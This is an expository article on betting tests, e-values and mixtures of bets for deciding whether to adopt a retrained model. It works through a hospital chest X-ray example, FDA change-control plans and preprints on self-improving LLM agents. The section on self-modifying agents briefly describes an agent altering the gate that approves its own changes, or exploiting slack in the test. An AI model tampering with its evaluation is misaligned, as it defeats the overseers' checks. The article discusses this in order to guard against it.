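# Betting tests, e-values and conservative mixtures for controlling the risk of deployed and updated models

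## The decision to keep, replace or withdraw a model

Developers often retrain machine-learning models after release, and the conditions in which the models work change, so an operator has to decide repeatedly whether to keep a model, replace it with a newer version or withdraw it. Two kinds of tools help operators make this decision as evidence arrives. Betting tests measure the evidence for a new model by the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the new model is better. That wealth is an e-value, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the new model is no better, and the operator can check it at any time without raising the stated limit on the chance of a wrong approval. Conservative mixtures let the new model make only some of the decisions and leave the rest to a model the operator already trusts, which limits the total loss if the new model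 performs badly.

The word "mixture" has two senses in this field. A mixture of bets averages several gamblers' wealth to combine evidence about a single question. A baseline mixture combines models' actions by setting the share of decisions each model makes. An operator can use either without the other.

### One incumbent and one candidate

Suppose a hospital runs a model, the incumbent, that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung. Its developer offers a retrained version, the candidate, and does not change it during the trial. For some weeks both models read every incoming X-ray, but doctors see only the incumbent's flags. A radiologist later records the correct answer for each case, and the hospital has to decide when, if ever, to switch to the candidate.

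The operator assigns each reading a loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. A finer scale could assign a larger loss to a missed collapsed lung than to a false alarm, as long as the loss stays within fixed bounds. A model's risk is its expected loss, which with this 0/1 loss is its long-run error rate. The operator has to estimate the risk from the losses on a finite number of patients.

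Suppose that on 1,000 X-rays, both models were right on 860 and both were wrong on 60. Only the candidate was right on 45, and only the incumbent was right on 35, so the incumbent made 105 errors and the candidate made 95. The paired difference on a case is the incumbent's loss minus the candidate's loss. It equals +1 on the 45 cases, −1 on the 35 and 0 on the other 920, so only the 80 cases where exactly one model erred favor either model. The average difference is 0.01, a gain of one percentage point for the candidate. Scoring both models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise because the errors they share on hard cases cancel out. With these error rates, the variance of the difference is about 0.08 per pair of readings, compared with about 0.18 if each model read different patients.

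The evidence must overturn the null hypothesis that the candidate is no better than the incumbent, meaning that the true average of the paired difference is zero or less. A false approval is adopting a candidate for which this hypothesis is true, including one exactly as good as the incumbent, which does no damage but brings no benefit. If the candidate is strictly worse, the mistake is a harmful approval. In the example, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would win at least 45 of the 80 disputed cases about 16% of the time, just as a fair coin would, so ten fewer errors are weak evidence.

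The opposite mistake is a missed improvement, where the operator rejects a candidate that is better. Power is the probability of approving such a candidate within the available data. If the one-point advantage is real, a single test after 1,000 cases that allows a 5% chance of false approval would detect it only about 30% of the time, by the usual normal approximation. The hospital would need roughly 5,000 cases to reach 80% power. An operator who never approves anything makes no false approvals but has no power, so a limit on false approvals means little without a figure for power.

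Withdrawal calls for a similar test of the incumbent alone. The hospital might set a ceiling of 12% on the error rate and take as the null hypothesis that the rate is still below it. Strong evidence against this hypothesis would justify returning to an older version or to radiologists working unaided. Here the test should limit the chance of a false alarm, which would take a sound model out of use.

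### Why a rising score is not enough

The simplest rule is to adopt the candidate if its score is higher. After 1,000 X-rays, a hospital using this rule would adopt a candidate with a true one-point advantage about 86% of the time and a candidate with no advantage about 48% of the time. More data reduce the chance of adopting a clearly worse candidate, but a candidate equal to the incumbent will score higher in almost half of all comparisons at any sample size.

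How much this matters depends on how many of the candidates are good. If one candidate in ten has the one-point advantage and the other nine have none, about 83% of the rule's approvals are false. With the 5% test, about 60% are still false, because it approves few good candidates as well as few useless ones. Limiting the chance of approving each useless candidate to 5% therefore does not limit false approvals to 5% of all approvals.

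Testing more candidates raises the chance of approving a useless one. If an operator runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and all 20 candidates are useless, the probability of at least one false approval, called the family-wise error, is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An operator who knows that exactly 20 candidates will come can keep this error to 5% by testing each at 0.25%. The operator can't divide the 5% equally in this way when the number of updates is open-ended, and making a test stricter reduces its power to detect useful candidates.

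Testing one candidate repeatedly also raises the error rate. Suppose the hospital tests after every batch of 100 X-rays and stops at the first result below 5%. The trial can then end on a lucky streak for the candidate but never on an unlucky one. Successive tests share most of their data, so 20 tests of one candidate raise the error rate less than single tests of 20 separate candidates. But if testing never ends, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent is certain to get a result below 5% eventually. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem about how far random sums wander.

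Repeated looks at the data and multiple candidates need separate corrections. An anytime-valid test keeps its error limit however often the operator looks and whenever the trial stops, but the limit covers only one candidate. Across twenty such tests at 5%, the probability of a false approval can reach 64%. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), a single-author preprint on agents that rewrite their own prompts, states explicitly that its guarantee holds for each candidate and not for the whole run.

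The same preprint tested the simple rule on small Qwen2.5 language models solving school mathematics problems. The rule compared each proposed prompt with the current one on the same 40 problems in every round. When the experiment included one large, genuine improvement, 30–42% of the changes the rule adopted were false approvals. When no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random, the rule adopted 13–21 changes per run, of which 72–100% were false, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. These figures come from five runs per setting, and ZayxShawn judged each change on 120 separate problems, so the false-approval labels contain some error.

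The pattern was similar with larger models and harder tasks. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, also a preprint, found that on average 45.59% of the updates adopted under the simple rule were not improvements. That rule still reached the highest final score in two of their six settings. When real gains are plentiful, an operator can approve many updates that aren't improvements and still end up with a better model.

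A simulation in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the damage depends on the task. Its programs repeatedly changed the settings of a numerical integration routine and kept any change that looked better on eight sampled problems. At one accuracy requirement, 76.5% of the runs had at least one false approval, and all of those runs had at least one that was strictly harmful. At a stricter requirement, none of the 2,000 runs had a false approval.

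Selection also introduces bias, because the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the quality of the model chosen. In an image-classification experiment, Wu and colleagues trained three variants of a model and picked the one that scored best on development images, where it beat its parent by 0.428 percentage points. On 25,000 new draws from a separate pool, only the variant was right on 401 and only the parent on 405, so the gain had vanished. A candidate therefore has to be tested on cases that were not used to choose it.

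### Three kinds of data

The calculations so far assume that the X-rays are independent draws from one distribution, so one patient's result carries no information about the next. Under this assumption, each model has a single risk, and whether the candidate is better does not change over time.

In practice the distribution often drifts. *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, a research project the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began with the University of California San Francisco in December 2020, lists shifts in clinical practice, new diseases and changes in patients among the causes of declining performance. A model's risk then varies over time. If the candidate is two points better in winter and two points worse in summer, a winter trial can be right about winter but misleading about the year as a whole.

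Deploying a model can itself cause drift. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) considers an agent whose adopted changes alter the cases that determine its later performance. The process that generates the changes may also exploit any slack in the statistical test. Sengupta combines published tests with a correction for the drift, but leaves open whether the combination still limits family-wise error.

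Adversarial data are outcomes that may follow any pattern, including one chosen in response to past decisions. A bank's fraud data are close to adversarial, because criminals study which payments go through and change their methods. The hospital has no such opponent, but its operator may still want a guarantee that holds without assumptions about future patients. If no distribution is assumed, risk in the sense of expected loss is undefined. The operator can instead compare the loss incurred on the observed sequence with the loss another strategy would have incurred on the same sequence.

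### Tests that gate a switch and mixtures that divide decisions

A gate leaves every decision with the incumbent until the evidence for the candidate reaches a threshold set in advance. In a betting test, the gambler's wealth grows when the candidate wins a disputed case and shrinks when it loses one. The operator switches to the candidate if the wealth reaches 20. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of false approval to 5%. If the data run out first, the incumbent stays. This suits the hospital, which can run both models on the same X-ray at little extra cost while only one influences treatment. The 5% limit does not cover how long a good candidate will wait, or the errors that patients suffer because of the delay.

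A baseline mixture starts to use the candidate before anyone knows whether it is better. The hospital might act on the trusted model's reading for 90% of the X-rays and on the candidate's for 10%, then adjust the shares each week as losses accumulate, with no separate approval step. The guarantee limits total loss, usually by bounding regret, which is the extra loss compared with a named strategy such as keeping the trusted model throughout. Such bounds can hold even for adversarial data. However, some patients receive the worse model's reading while the shares adjust, and the trusted model may keep a share even after the candidate has proved better. Some services also cannot divide their decisions between models, for instance because every user must receive the same version.

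### Medical devices and self-modifying agents

The law governing this decision is most developed for medical software. FDA traditionally reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. In 2019, FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* distinguished "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, from adaptive ones, which change as they learn from use. It introduced the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes before making them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress gave these plans a statutory basis in 2022, and about 1,450 AI-enabled devices have been authorized in the United States.

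FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in final form in August 2025. The guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each.

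Under the December 2024 version of FDA's guidance, which the August 2025 text replaced, the manufacturer proposes the performance measures, acceptance criteria and statistical tests for such a plan in advance. It compares each modified device with both the original and the most recent version. The comparison with the original helps to catch bio-creep, a gradual decline through changes that each look tolerable. If a modification fails its criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not implement the change. The manufacturer may test again, however, if the cause of the failure lies outside the plan. The second test gives the same candidate another chance to pass, so an error limit that ignores it will be too optimistic.

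On August 18, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices built on generative AI. Its topics include monitoring after release. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that such devices can change when their underlying model, prompts or guardrails change, and that the agency is weighing whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. That exchange would shift part of the burden of proof from a single trial to evidence gathered while the device is treating patients.

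Agents that revise their own prompts, memory or code face the same choice much more often. Gao and colleagues divide the process into a solver that performs tasks, a proposer that generates changes and a gate that accepts or rejects them. Their experiments ran through 30 proposals in a row without human review between them, and each proposal could draw on the results of earlier ones. An agent with access to its own code could also alter the gate. Wu and colleagues therefore place the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that no candidate can modify. Their guarantee holds only while that layer works as declared.

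## How a bet becomes a valid sequential test

A betting test turns the hospital's paired differences into a running measure of evidence, and a short proof shows that the test keeps its error limit. The difference on one X-ray, X, is positive when the candidate did better, and it lies between −1 and 1 if each loss lies between 0 and 1.

### The wealth process

Before the radiologist scores each X-ray, the gambler stakes a fraction λ of current wealth, between 0 and 1, on the candidate. The result then multiplies the wealth by 1 + λX. Writing Wₜ for the wealth after case t,

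Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜXₜ), with W₀ = 1.

At a stake of 0.5, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a loss multiplies it by 0.5 and a tie leaves it unchanged. The wealth cannot become negative because the gambler never stakes more than they have. A stake of 1 would double the wealth at each win, but a single loss would reduce it to zero, and no later win could raise it again. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it.

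The stake may depend on every earlier result, but the gambler has to fix it before seeing the next one. Suppose the null hypothesis is true, so that the expected value of the next difference is zero or less whatever has happened so far. The past determines both Wₜ₋₁ and λₜ, so the expected wealth after the next case is

Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ × E[Xₜ | past]) ≤ Wₜ₋₁.

A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value, given the past, never exceeds its current value. If the two are always equal, as they are when the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, the process is also a martingale. Applying the inequality case by case shows that the expected wealth after any fixed number of cases is at most 1, however the gambler varies the stake.

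The argument fails if the stake can depend on the result. A gambler who saw the results first would stake 0.5 on the wins and nothing on the losses, and the wealth would grow even for a useless candidate. An operator who discards disputed cases after seeing which model won them makes the same mistake.

A similar bet tests the risk of a single model. Ramdas and Wang use the factor 1 + λ(Z − μ) in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2024) to test whether a quantity Z between 0 and 1 has a mean of at most μ. For the hospital's 12% ceiling, Z would be the incumbent's loss and μ would be 0.12, so errors would raise the wealth and correct readings would lower it. Setting Z = (X + 1)/2 and μ = 1/2 gives the paired test again, with the stake on a different scale.

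### Ville's inequality

If the null hypothesis is true, the expected wealth is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability that the wealth is at least 20 at a single time chosen in advance is at most 1/20. The hospital, however, wants to check the wealth after every X-ray and switch as soon as it reaches 20. Ville's inequality allows this because, under the null hypothesis, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

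To prove it, choose any number of cases n and alter the gambler's strategy in one respect. When the wealth first reaches 1/α, the gambler stops betting and sets every later stake to zero. This is a legitimate strategy, because the decision to stop uses only past results, so the expected wealth after n cases is still at most 1. Call this final wealth V. If the wealth reached 1/α at some point in the n cases, V is at least 1/α, and otherwise V is at least 0. Therefore

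1 ≥ E[V] ≥ (1/α) × P(the wealth reaches 1/α within n cases),

and the probability on the right is at most α. The same limit holds for every n, so it also holds for a trial that never ends.

The inequality is slightly loose because wealth moves in jumps. At a stake of 0.5, a single case can multiply wealth by at most 1.5, so wealth that crosses 20 lands between 20 and 30. If the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent and the models keep disagreeing, wealth either crosses 20 or shrinks toward zero. Since the expected wealth stays at 1, the probability of crossing times the average wealth at the crossing must equal 1. The chance of false approval is therefore between 1/30 and 1/20, or 3.3% and 5%. Ramdas and colleagues identify this overshoot as the main source of looseness and consider it minor in practice.

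### A candidate that wins 70% of the disputed cases

With a 5% limit, the wealth threshold is 20. At a stake of 0.5, seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6. One loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so a candidate that loses once before reaching the threshold needs ten wins.

Logarithms show how fast the wealth grows on a more typical run, because they turn the product into a sum. Each win adds ln 1.5, or 0.405, to the log wealth, and each loss subtracts ln 2, or 0.693. If the candidate truly wins 70% of the disputed cases, the average change is

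0.7 × 0.405 − 0.3 × 0.693 ≈ 0.076 per disputed pair.

The threshold is ln 20, or about 3.00, so crossing it takes about 40 disputed pairs on average. The hospital's two models disagree on 8% of X-rays, so the hospital would need to read about 500 X-rays. At that rate of disagreement, winning 70% of the disputes amounts to an advantage of 3.2 percentage points.

Individual trials vary widely around this average. Counting all possible sequences of wins and losses shows that half of such trials cross within 27 disputed cases, while about 32% have not crossed after 40. A hospital that could collect only 40 disputed cases would have 68% power. A conventional test run once, after exactly 40 disputed cases, would have about 81% power, but the hospital could not stop it early or extend it past the fortieth case.

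### E-values, e-processes and how to combine them

The gambler's wealth after 1,000 X-rays is an e-value because its expected value is at most 1 under every distribution the null hypothesis allows. Another example is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under a rival hypothesis divided by their probability under a single null distribution. In the disputed cases, a stake of 0.5 multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 after a win and by 0.5 after a loss. These factors equal the likelihood ratios of a 75% win rate to a 50% win rate, since 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The stake therefore determines what size of advantage the test is best at detecting.

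An e-process is a running statistic that is an e-value whenever one stops, provided that the decision to stop uses only what has already happened. The wealth process is an e-process because stopping is the same as setting every later stake to zero. A statistic can be an e-value at each fixed time without being an e-process. Suppose an operator runs an ordinary 5% test after every batch and records 20 if the result is significant and 0 if it is not. Each entry is an e-value, since it equals 20 with probability at most 5%. But an operator who stops at the first 20 will see one far more than 5% of the time, so the sequence is not an e-process.

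Some e-processes are not the wealth of any single gambler. When the null hypothesis allows a very wide range of distributions, there may be no single game in which wealth can grow. Ramdas and colleagues describe playing a separate game against each distribution and taking the lowest wealth as the evidence. The paired test does not need this, because the same bet works against every distribution whose conditional mean is zero or less.

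E-values from successive trials can be multiplied. Suppose one hospital ends its trial with an e-value of 8, and this persuades a second hospital to test the same candidate on new patients, where the e-value is 4. The product is 32, which crosses the threshold of 20, although neither trial did so alone. The product is valid if the second e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given everything that happened in the first trial. Once the first result is known, the expected product is then at most the first e-value, whose expected value is at most 1. Ramdas and Wang show that the second trial can be designed after the first has ended. The wealth process is a product of this kind, with one conditional e-value for each X-ray.

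Multiplying two e-values computed from the same patients is not always valid. For example, an e-value that equals 2 or 0 with equal probability has an expected value of 1, but its square equals 4 or 0 and has an expected value of 2.

A weighted average of e-values, by contrast, is valid however the e-values depend on one another, even if they are computed from the same data. Its expected value is the same weighted average of their expected values, so it stays at or below 1. A mixture of bets that place different stakes on the same X-rays is therefore itself an e-process.

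The operator has to set the weights before seeing the data they apply to. Picking the richest gambler afterward is not allowed because the largest of several e-values may not be an e-value itself. If two independent e-values each equal 2 or 0 with equal probability, the larger one equals 2 three times in four, so its expected value is 1.5, above the maximum of 1 allowed under the null hypothesis. The weights can still change during the trial. Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, apply betting tests to language models and revise the weights before each observation using only the results so far. Each factor in the product is then still a conditional e-value, so the error limit still holds.

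### What stopping does to p-values and e-values

A p-value is a statistic whose probability of being α or less is at most α when the null hypothesis is true, for every α between 0 and 1. Small p-values are therefore evidence against the null hypothesis, as are large e-values. The usual p-value has this property when the sample size is fixed in advance, but loses it when the operator stops because the p-value has become small. In the preprint *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated a two-arm clinical trial with a target false-positive rate of 2.5%. With 20 uncorrected looks at the data, the actual rate was 13–15%.

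A p-value depends on the stopping rule, even when the data are identical. Ramdas and Wang give an example that fits the hospital. Suppose a candidate wins the first two disputed cases, loses the third and wins the next five. The p-value is 0.035 if the plan was to stop after eight cases and 0.078 if it was to stop after five wins in a row. An operator who kept no record of the plan cannot tell which is correct. The gambler's wealth at a stake of 0.5 is 1.5⁷ × 0.5, or about 8.5, under either plan.

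The reciprocal of an e-value is a p-value. By Markov's inequality, an e-value e has a probability of at most α of reaching 1/α under the null hypothesis, so 1/e has a probability of at most α of being α or less. An e-value of 20 becomes a p-value of 0.05. For an e-process, the reciprocal of the highest value so far is also a p-value, and it stays valid under any stopping rule. If the wealth peaks at 25 and then drops to 5, this p-value stays at 0.04, but the current e-value is only 5. The highest wealth so far is not an e-value, because a bettor can't know at the time that the wealth has peaked and so can't be sure of stopping with that amount.

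The reciprocal of an e-value is a conservative p-value because Markov's inequality uses only the e-value's mean. The inequality is exact only if the e-value is always either 0 or 1/α. In a standard two-sided test on normally distributed data, Ramdas and Wang find that the ordinary p-value falls to 0.01 when the test statistic is 2.58 standard deviations from zero. One natural e-value reaches 100 only at 3.27 standard deviations, where the ordinary p-value is about 0.001.

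The reciprocal of a p-value is generally not an e-value. If a p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its reciprocal has an infinite mean. Valid conversions exist, but they lose evidence. For example, one turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 9, which converts back to a p-value of 0.11.

### From Ville to bounded means

Jean Ville brought martingales into probability theory in 1939 and proved the inequality now named after him. According to Ramdas and Wang, he wanted to expose flaws in Richard von Mises's theory of randomness, not to build statistical tests. Abraham Wald founded sequential analysis in the 1940s with a test that tracks a likelihood ratio and stops when it crosses an upper or lower boundary. From the late 1960s, Herbert Robbins and his colleagues developed tests and confidence intervals that stay valid at all times, instead of relying on a single planned stopping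 rule.

Glenn Shafer's work on testing by betting, first posted in 2019, argued for using a bettor's wealth to communicate evidence. The name "e-value" dates from 2020, when several researchers who had been using different terms agreed on it in a video call. That year, Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas applied betting to the means of bounded quantities without assuming a particular distribution. The hospital's paired test is of this type. The monograph by Ramdas and Wang collects much of this work.

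### Power and the choice of loss

A valid test can still have little power. A stake of 0.5 makes wealth grow in the long run only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disputed cases. In the hospital's 1,000 X-rays, the candidate won 45 of 80, or 56%. The gambler's wealth would have ended at 1.5⁴⁵ × 0.5³⁵, or about 0.002, even though the candidate made fewer errors. If the candidate's true win rate had been 56%, more data would have reduced the wealth further. A smaller stake would have done better, but even the best constant stake, chosen with hindsight, would have left the gambler with only about 1.9.

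A sequential test can finish sooner than a fixed-sample test without losing power. Ramdas and Wang simulated a test of a fair coin against one that lands heads 60% of the time, with both error rates set at 5%. The best test with a fixed sample size needs 280 tosses. A version of Wald's test, which rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 20 and stops without rejecting it when the wealth falls to 0.05, needed about 139 tosses on average when the coin was biased. Designing this test required knowing the exact alternative in advance, which an operator testing a new model does not.

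In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulated trials, a betting test had 72.3% power when the operator looked at the data 20 times on a fixed schedule. A conventional sequential design calibrated for that schedule had 86.1% power, and both needed about 140 patients per arm on average. The betting test did better when monitoring was continuous. Sokolova and Sokolov also warn that a bet tuned to an effect much larger or smaller than the true one can have very little power.

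The error limit also doesn't guarantee that the loss measures what matters. Suppose the 45 cases the candidate won were all false alarms it avoided, and the 35 it lost were all collapsed lungs it missed. With a loss of 1 for every error, the candidate comes out ahead by 10. With a loss of 1 for a missed collapsed lung and 0.2 for a false alarm, it comes out behind by 26. A betting test using the first loss could approve this candidate while its error limit still holds.

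A similar problem arises when an automated grader replaces the radiologist. Park and colleagues looked for the smallest compressed version of a Llama language model that would lose no more than 10% of its performance on trivia questions. When they used a larger language model as the grader and did not correct its scores, the versions they selected could exceed that limit, and the excess was larger with a worse grader. A betting test on such scores would control errors only about the risk calculated from them, which can differ from the model's true risk.

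The correction requires some human labels. For each labeled question, the corrected loss is the grader's average loss on a batch of unlabeled questions, plus the human-scored loss on the labeled question, minus the grader's loss on that same question. The expected value of this corrected loss is the model's true risk, so a betting test on it is a valid test of the risk the operator cares about. However, the corrected loss can range from −1 to 2, rather than 0 to 1, so the gambler has to bet more cautiously to keep the wealth from becoming negative. With a target risk of 10%, the largest allowable stake in the betting formula falls by about half, from 1.11 to 0.53.

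## Choosing the stake and averaging over stakes

The error limit holds for any stake the gambler fixes in advance. But a stake that suits a candidate winning 70% of the disputed cases can make the test miss the improvement in one winning 56%, and the operator seldom knows the win rate before the trial. The operator can estimate the right stake from the results so far, or divide the gambler's starting money among several stakes.

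### Kelly's stake

Suppose the candidate wins each disputed case with probability p. At a stake of λ, the expected log growth, meaning the average change in log wealth per disputed pair, is

g(λ) = p ln(1 + λ) + (1 − p) ln(1 − λ).

By the law of large numbers, log wealth per pair converges to g(λ), so over a long trial wealth grows exponentially if g(λ) is positive and shrinks toward zero if it is negative. Expected wealth is a poor guide for choosing the stake. With p = 0.6, staking everything on each pair maximizes expected wealth, which after 20 pairs is 1.2²⁰, or about 38. But the gambler has money left only if the candidate wins all 20 pairs, which happens in about one trial in 27,000.

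Setting the derivative of g to zero gives p/(1 + λ) = (1 − p)/(1 − λ), and the solution is

λ = 2p − 1.

This is called Kelly's stake, after John Kelly, who analyzed repeated gambling this way in 1956. It is 0.4 when the win rate p is 70% and 0.2 when p is 60%. If p is one half or less, the best stake is zero.

Take a candidate that wins 60% of the disputed cases. Since the hospital's models disagree on 8% of X-rays, this is an advantage of 1.6 percentage points. At the Kelly stake of 0.2, the expected log growth is

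0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 ≈ 0.020 per disputed pair,

and wealth reaches 20 after about 3.00/0.0201, or 149, disputed pairs. That means reading some 1,860 X-rays. At a stake of 0.5, the growth is 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.693 ≈ −0.034, so wealth tends to zero although the candidate is better. Only an early lucky run can carry it to 20. At this win rate, wealth raised to the power 0.239 is a martingale, and wealth that crosses 20 lands between 20 and 30. The chance of ever crossing is therefore between 30^−0.239 and 20^−0.239, or 44% and 49%. With unlimited data, the test would still miss this improvement more often than it found it.

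Staking too little reduces growth much less than staking too much does. At half the Kelly stake, 0.1, growth is 0.015 and the wait is about 199 pairs, a third longer than at the Kelly stake. At double the Kelly stake, 0.4, growth is slightly negative.

### Rules that learn the stake

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, introduced a rule called aGRAPA that approximately maximizes growth using estimates from earlier cases. For a paired difference X with mean μ and variance σ², the approximation ln(1 + λX) ≈ λX − λ²X²/2 turns expected log growth into a quadratic in λ. Its maximum is at μ/(σ² + μ²). The rule puts in the mean and variance observed so far and keeps the result between 0 and a cap, here one half:

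λₜ = min{ max(μ̂ₜ₋₁, 0) / (σ̂²ₜ₋₁ + μ̂²ₜ₋₁), 1/2 }.

With 0/1 losses, the denominator is the share of cases on which the models disagreed. The formula reduces to (wins − losses)/(wins + losses), which is Kelly's stake at the observed win rate. After the hospital's 45 wins and 35 losses, the formula gives a stake of 0.125 on the next case.

The online Newton step adjusts the previous stake instead of computing a new one from the totals. After each case it finds the slope of the log wealth at the stake just used,

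gₜ = Xₜ/(1 + λₜXₜ),

which shows whether a larger or smaller stake would have done better. It then moves the stake in that direction:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + c × gₜ/(1 + g₁² + … + gₜ²), cut back to the range from 0 to 1/2.

The constant c is 2/(2 − ln 3), or about 2.22. The sum of squared slopes estimates the curvature of the log wealth. This sum keeps growing, so the steps shrink. After 200 disputed cases, one result moves the stake by only about 0.01.

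Both rules must calculate the stake for each case from earlier cases only. If the aGRAPA formula included the current result, it would stake 0.5 on an opening win and nothing on an opening loss, so a useless candidate that wins half the time would have an expected wealth of 1.25 after the first case. When results arrive in batches, the stake for each batch may depend only on the results of earlier batches. For this reason, Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in the preprint *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, hold the stake constant within each round when they compare two versions of a prompt or skill file on up to 200 questions per round.

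Early in a trial, the estimates rest on very few results. If the first stake is 0 and the first disputed case is a win, both rules raise the stake to the cap of 0.5. A loss on the second case then halves the wealth, and both rules return to a stake of 0. After one win and one loss, the gambler must multiply the remaining wealth by 40 to reach the threshold. The cap limits this damage, and so does adding invented data to the record. For a related family of tests, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas start the running mean with a fictitious observation of 1/2 and the variance with 1/4.

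### Learned stakes after a change

A rule that averages over the entire record responds slowly when the candidate's advantage changes. Suppose the candidate wins only 40% of the first 200 disputed cases, and then a change in the patients raises its win rate to 60%. The candidate has 80 wins and 120 losses at that point, and aGRAPA stakes nothing until the deficit of 40 is gone. This takes another 200 disputed cases, because the candidate gains a net one win in every five. A gambler who had started at the change would probably have finished by then. The Newton step starts to bet sooner because it carries forward a stake of 0 rather than a deficit, but its steps are small by then.

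Stakes respond faster when they are fitted only to recent data. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in the preprint *On E-Backtesting*, simulated a bank whose model assumes constant market volatility. The true volatility rises and falls, so the model underestimates large losses only in some periods. The gambler bets that the model underestimates them. Wealth passed 20 within 1,000 trading days in 2.78% of 10,000 runs when stakes were fitted to all past data, and in 18.80% when they were fitted to the last 50 days. When the bank's error was constant, using only the last 50 days lowered the success rate slightly, from 95.31% to 91.94%.

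A better stake does not undo earlier losses. Yin and colleagues point out that a gambler who lost money in an earlier period has to win it back before the new evidence counts. They therefore start an additional gambler in every round.

### The cost of averaging

The gambler can avoid estimating anything by dividing the initial wealth of 1 among several accounts, each with its own constant stake, and never moving money between them. If account j has stake λⱼ and receives a share wⱼ, the total wealth is

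Mₜ = w₁Wₜ(λ₁) + … + wₖWₜ(λₖ),

where Wₜ(λ) is the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and always stakes λ. This is a mixture of bets, and therefore an e-process.

Its cost follows in one line. No account can be negative, so the total is at least as large as any single account: Mₜ ≥ wⱼWₜ(λⱼ). Taking logarithms,

ln Mₜ ≥ ln Wₜ(λⱼ) − ln(1/wⱼ).

The mixture's log wealth therefore trails that of its best component by at most ln(1/weight), however long the trial runs and whatever the data are. With six equal weights, this limit is ln 6, or about 1.79. In the 60% example, a gambler with the right stake gains about 0.020 in log wealth per pair, so making up 1.79 takes about 89 more pairs, or 238 in total instead of 149.

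That is an upper limit, because the other accounts also contribute. Suppose the six stakes are 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.6. On a record with 60% wins, the accounts at 0.1 and 0.3 grow too, and the mixture reaches 20 after about 213 pairs. The table gives the number of disputed pairs needed when the share of wins stays constant.

| Candidate's win rate | Kelly stake | Stake of 0.5 | Six-stake mixture | All stakes from 0 to 1, equally weighted |
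|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 599 | wealth shrinks | 955 | 1,117 |
| 60% | 149 | wealth shrinks | 213 | 241 |
| 70% | 37 | 40 | 44 | 51 |

Although no money moves between accounts, the mixture's overall stake shifts toward the stakes that have done well, because it is the average of the six stakes weighted by the current account balances. After the hospital's 45 wins and 35 losses, the accounts with large stakes have lost nearly everything, and the overall stake has fallen from 0.35 to about 0.17. The total wealth is 0.65, compared with 0.002 for a gambler who staked 0.5 throughout.

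The accounts may also set their stakes by adaptive rules. Oestmann and Dickhaus averaged two such accounts, one using a rule fitted to past bets and the other a rule fitted to past losses re-scored under the bank's current forecast. In a simulation where the forecasts jumped at random, wealth reached 20 in 0.36% of runs with the first rule, 6.39% with the second and 3.03% with the average. In another, where the bank underestimated losses by a constant amount, the figures were 95.32%, 92.75% and 95.31%. The average had less power than the better rule in the first simulation and almost the same power in the second.

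### Cover's universal portfolio

The weights can form a continuous prior over stakes, which turns the sum into an integral. *M-estimation with e-statistics* (Wang and Ramdas, 2026) gives this form for bounded data, along with an even split between a bet that the mean is higher than claimed and a bet that it is lower. A continuous prior gives each individual stake zero weight, so the ln(1/weight) bound is infinite and the loss from averaging has to be bounded another way.

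Spread the money evenly over all stakes from −1 to 1, where a negative stake bets on the incumbent. After a wins and b losses in n disputed cases, the integral gives a wealth of 2ⁿ × a! b!/(n + 1)!. The best constant stake in hindsight is (a − b)/n, which would have produced 2ⁿ × (a/n)ᵃ(b/n)ᵇ. Dividing the second by the first gives

(n + 1) × [n!/(a! b!)] × (a/n)ᵃ(b/n)ᵇ.

Everything after the factor n + 1 is the probability of exactly a wins in n independent cases when the win rate is a/n. A probability is at most 1, so the mixture's log wealth is at most ln(n + 1) below that of the best constant stake, for every sequence of results. A test of whether the candidate is better has to exclude negative stakes, because they would gain wealth on a worse candidate. Doubling the weight on stakes between 0 and 1 keeps the same bound relative to the best stake in that range.

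After 1,000 disputed cases, the mixture's log-wealth is at most 6.9 below that of the best fixed stake, while the Kelly stake in the 60% example would have gained about 20. This gap grows at most logarithmically in n, while the Kelly stake's gain grows in proportion to n, so the mixture's growth per pair eventually approaches the Kelly rate without any knowledge of p.

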